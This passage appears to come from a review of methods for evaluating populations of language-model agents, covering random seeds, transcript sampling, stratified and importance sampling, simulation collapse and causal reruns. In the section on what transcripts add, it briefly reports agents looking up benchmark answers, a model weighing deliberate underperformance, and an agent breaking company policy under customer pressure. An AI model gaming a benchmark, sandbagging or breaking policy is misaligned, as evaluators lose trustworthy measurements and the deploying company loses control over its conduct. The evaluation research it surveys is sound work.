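Separate runs or time periods can also be related. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) is based on 468 runs but only three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a simulation. Runs with the same seed started with the same opinions, and the paper warns that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 different seeds to simulate a technology forum and compared the results with 30 separate months of a real one, Voat. Those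 months come from the same community, so they probably provide less information than 30 independent observations would.

Repeated runs also can't show the effect of conditions that the evaluator keeps fixed, such as the order in which a prompt lists the options. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had pairs of agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or defect. With the model Qwen3-14B, 30 runs gave a consistent cooperation rate of 85%, but listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered the rate by 58 percentage points.

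### Sampling transcripts

An evaluator who can't read every transcript can read a simple random sample, which gives each transcript the same chance of selection and supports estimates for the whole set. But if all the transcripts come from one run, those estimates apply only to that run. For example, METR's sample of 30 trajectories can't show how far a coordinator's assignments would spread in another incident. One transcript from each of 30 runs is better evidence about the system in general than 30 transcripts from a single run.

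Stratified sampling divides the runs or transcripts into groups and samples each group separately, which lets the evaluator take more from a small but important group. Each group's rate then has to count in proportion to the group's real size:

estimated rate = Σ (group's share of all runs × rate in the group's sample)

Suppose 10% of runs have unusually heavy message traffic. An evaluator examines 150 of these and 150 ordinary runs, and finds harm in three of the heavy-traffic runs and none of the ordinary ones. The raw rate is three in 300, or 1%, but weighting each group by its share of all runs gives an estimate of 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.2%.

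Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest oversampling several groups, including runs that hit a token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks whose results vary between attempts. They also recommend simple statistics, such as message counts, to find outliers. Somebody still has to read the logs, though. In their example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some cases in which an agent refused a task, but missed refusals that were worded differently.

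### Correcting a cheap simulation

Random samples can also correct a population measure that comes from an approximation that uses fewer model calls. *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulated how people would react over eight rounds of news about a fictional chemical attack on a subway. Asking a language model for every decision of ten million agents would take 80 million calls. APS instead asks it about some typical agents and some very unusual ones, then gives the remaining agents answers based on those of similar agents.

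It then audits some of the remaining agents by asking the full model what they would do. If hᵢ is the approximate probability that agent i chooses an option, yᵢ is 1 if the full model chooses it and 0 if not, and ψᵢ is the agent's chance of being in the audit, then

corrected share = (1/N) Σ hᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − hᵢ)/ψᵢ

The first sum covers all agents and the second only the audited ones. For example, suppose the approximation predicts that 6,000 of 10,000 agents will stay at home. In an audit of 500 random agents (ψ = 0.05), 250 would stay, but the approximation predicted 300 for the same agents. Dividing the shortfall of 50 by 0.05 gives 1,000 agents, so the corrected share is 50% instead of 60%.

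On average, this gives the share that the full model would produce from the agents' current situations, and a poor approximation only makes the result more variable. With 10,000 agents and 12,300 calls, the correction reduced the distance to a full simulation from 0.075 to 0.019, where 0 means identical distributions. In another test, a simpler method that also used stratified sampling came close to APS for the same number of calls (0.016 compared with 0.011).

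At ten million agents, APS used 209,900 calls and ended at a distance of 0.094. It reduced the number of calls by a factor of 381, but the time fell only from 9.6 days to 27 hours because most of the work lay outside the language model. The reported confidence interval, 0.0938 to 0.0942, is misleadingly narrow. The intervals shrink with the number of agents as if each agent were an independent observation, so they don't show how much another run would differ.

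The correction applies to totals, not to individual agents. Only 54% of the ten million agents ended with the same answer as in the full simulation, and the agents' uncorrected answers fed into later rounds. In a test with 10,000 agents, the distance ended at 0.015 but had reached 0.094 in an earlier round, so reporting only the final distance would hide a much larger error.

The accuracy of an approximation also depends on how the agents influence one another. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), the error of a simple approximation shrinks as 1/√N if every agent reacts to one population-wide number, such as the inflation rate. If agents react to their neighbours or community, the error may not shrink at all. Similarly, Baumann and Starnini found that replacing agents' different responses with an average caused no error where every agent had the same number of contacts, and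 the largest errors where a few agents had very many.

### The typical answer, many times over

The most natural way to simulate a population is to give each agent one person's characteristics and add up the answers. Özkan (2026) tested this in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, using profiles of 2,414 real survey respondents from Turkey. In each of 20 trials, 40 agents with different profiles chose among several reactions to a situation. For comparison, the same language model estimated in a single reply how the whole population would divide among those reactions.

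On average, 69% of the separate agents chose the most popular option, compared with 36% in the single estimate. Entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.77 nats, equivalent to a drop from about 4.3 equally popular options to 2.2. By Özkan's criterion, 85% of the trials collapsed in this way.

This comparison alone doesn't show which distribution is closer to real people, because both come from a language model. In a separate test against survey data, the single-estimate method produced answers that were 26% to 37% too spread out, so using it as the baseline may exaggerate the collapse. An election is a better check. Agents with individual profiles gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, but it had won 42.6%. The single estimate was close to the result, but Özkan attributes this to the model having memorized a well-known election.

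A single score can hide a loss of variety. Özkan's fidelity score is 100 × (1 − total variation distance). A deliberately compressed distribution scored 88, although its standard deviation was 11% too small. Reporting the spread separately makes the loss visible.

Larger models may help, but probably not enough on their own. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found that predictions of survey answers and behaviour mostly improved as more computing power was used in training. They tested models before the final training that turns them into assistants, because that training tends to reduce the variety of answers, but agents usually run on models that have had it.

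### Same average, opposite behaviour

In 9,115 runs, Bin Tareaf's study compared populations of 12 small open-weight models with published experiments on people. In one game, four agents repeatedly decided how much to put into a shared pool. Average first-round contributions matched the human figure for eight of the 11 models with enough data, but by the tenth round none did. People usually contribute less over time, while seven of the models ended up contributing more. An evaluator who measured only the first round would have concluded that most of these populations behaved like people.

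Another game shows how one average can hide opposite ways of deciding. One agent offers to split 100 points, and a second accepts or rejects the offer. Bin Tareaf changed the usual rules so that rejecting earned the second agent 40 points, then gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50. Rejecting is more profitable only for the six offers below 40, so a model that always made the profitable choice would reject 67% of offers. A model that rejected two thirds of offers at random, whatever their size, would have the same rate.

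The actual responses varied just as widely. Only one model switched from rejecting to accepting at the profitable point. Another rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as people reportedly do in the ordinary game, but this did not fit the new payoffs. A third accepted every offer, even when that meant getting 10 points instead of 40. Measuring the rejection rate at each offer, instead of overall, reveals these differences.

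A simulation can match every individual's average behavior and still get the group's behavior wrong. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares pairs of people with pairs of simulated agents. Every individual chooses each of two actions half the time, but when the first choice is visible, the second person copies it and the second agent does the opposite. If the choices are independent when the first is hidden, showing it raises agreement from 50% to 100% among people and lowers it from 50% to 0% among agents. A policy that helps people coordinate would thus appear harmful in the simulation.

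Different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern, a problem that researchers who build simulations call equifinality. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that the problem is worse with language models because nobody can inspect their rules the way one can inspect an equation. According to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, agreement on the total may be informative for a forecast under familiar conditions, but predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing how individuals respond.

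### One harmful run in a thousand

Suppose one run in 1,000 does serious harm, and an evaluator reads one transcript from each of 300 runs. Even if any transcript from a harmful run would reveal the harm, the chance of missing every case is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

or 74%. If the 300 transcripts instead come from three runs of 100 agents, the chance rises to 99.7%, because the evaluator has sampled only three runs. An average score wouldn't reveal the problem either. If harmless runs average 0.9 and harmful ones score zero, the overall average falls from 0.9 to 0.8991.

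After 300 runs without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. If the true rate is one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 15,000 to estimate the rate to within half its value.

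Yet a service with 100,000 runs a day would produce about 100 harmful ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent at this scale. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences from real use. If the simulation produced no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be a safer starting point.

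A stratified sample can find rare cases faster if harmful runs tend to share an observable trait. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and the 10% of runs with the heaviest traffic contain 80% of the harmful ones. A random sample of 300 transcripts from that group then has only a 9% chance of containing no harmful run. An automated check of every run can narrow the search further. If it detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would flag about nine harmful runs and 100 harmless ones in 10,000, leaving 109 to read. But both methods can miss a kind of harm that looks ordinary by the chosen measure.

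Statisticians can also make rare events more common in a sample. Importance sampling draws from a modified distribution in which failures are more likely, then gives those failures less weight to compensate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies it to harmful replies from language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but repeatedly moves computing power towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to turn harmful. Both methods estimate failures in the output of one model. Applying them to populations would require recognising early which runs are likely to fail, and neither paper tests this.

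### What transcripts add

Population measures can show that something went wrong, but usually not how. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining the whole trajectory. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both fail the task, and only the log distinguishes them. Logs have also shown agents finding a benchmark's answers online, and a model considering whether to underperform deliberately before answering honestly. A model's written reasoning doesn't fully explain why it acted, but its final answer contains no trace of such thoughts.

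Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents that handled customer requests for a simulated airline. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks. Without these, the average chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The doubling reflects the change in the benchmark more than hidden ability in the agents. Scores of 20.8% on 50 tasks and 40.0% on 25 both amount to about ten tasks, so the agents almost never passed the flawed tasks consistently, and removing those tasks halved the denominator. The researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they may have missed flaws that made other tasks too easy.

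GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break company policy when a simulated customer pressed for an exception, which would affect a choice between the two. The violation rate is also an aggregate measure, based on 13 tasks, but someone had to think of the behaviour and define it before a program could count it.

Kirgis and colleagues answer the objection that log analysis is expensive and relies on fallible language models. They argue that recognising a specific behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a language model to examine 2,184 transcripts in this way. The argument is weaker for populations, where an evaluator may need to analyse the combined log of a thousand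 agents, which is far too long for one model to read at once.

### From an unusual number to a tested cause

Population measures and transcripts work best in sequence:

1. Measure outcomes, agreement, spread and cost over repeated runs, and compare them with runs in which the agents can't communicate.
2. Find the runs or groups of agents with unusual values.
3. Read transcripts from these, along with a random sample of ordinary ones.
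4. Test the suspected cause by rerunning with one change, and compare the result with reruns that change nothing.

Ordinary transcripts are needed for comparison because many features of an unusual run may be just as common in other runs. Unchanged reruns are needed to show how much results vary when nothing has been altered.

Bin Tareaf's study of a naming game with 24 agents followed much of this sequence. Six models settled on a shared name within 50 exchanges, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. He first concluded from this that the agents were recalling the result of a known experiment instead of negotiating. An audit of the transcripts then suggested another explanation. Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name on the list.

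In new runs, each agent saw the names in its own random order. Five of the models still reached agreement, all on the same name, but took 75 to 129 exchanges. The agents therefore did favour a particular name, but the shared order had hidden the short negotiation they needed to agree on it. Neither the outcome statistics nor the transcripts could have settled this without the new runs.

The evidence for the individual steps varies. Hashemi and colleagues, among others, have compared repeated runs with independent baselines in populations of hundreds of agents. Dubois and colleagues offer practical guidance for finding unusual runs but don't measure how many failures people find by following it in large populations. METR combined counting and reading for 1,200 agents but couldn't rerun the incident.

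Most tests of suspected causes involve single agents or small teams. Canale and Soulis use placebo reruns with single agents, after checking that the restored run reproduces every recorded observation exactly. *DoVer* (2025) edits the suspected step in a team's run and continues from there, but each edit produces only one new run, so the result could be luck. For teams of personal assistants, Paliskara and colleagues compared their fix with simply trying again. For simulated societies, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) first measures the effect of an intervention, then checks whether the agents' actions occurred in the sequence that the proposed explanation requires.

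The final step takes many runs when harm is rare. Showing that a change halves a harm rate of one in 1,000 would take about 47,000 complete runs with the change and as many without it. An evaluator who can restart a harmful run from shortly before the harm needs far fewer. If the harm recurs in 60% of unchanged reruns and in 10% of those with the change, about 11 of each are enough. These reruns show whether the change prevents harm from that point, but not how often runs reach it.

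Restarting a population also requires restoring every agent's history, the messages in transit and the shared environment. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the question of which archived runs of single coding agents qualify for such tests as a separate one. The full sequence with placebo reruns is still only a proposal for populations of hundreds of agents or more.
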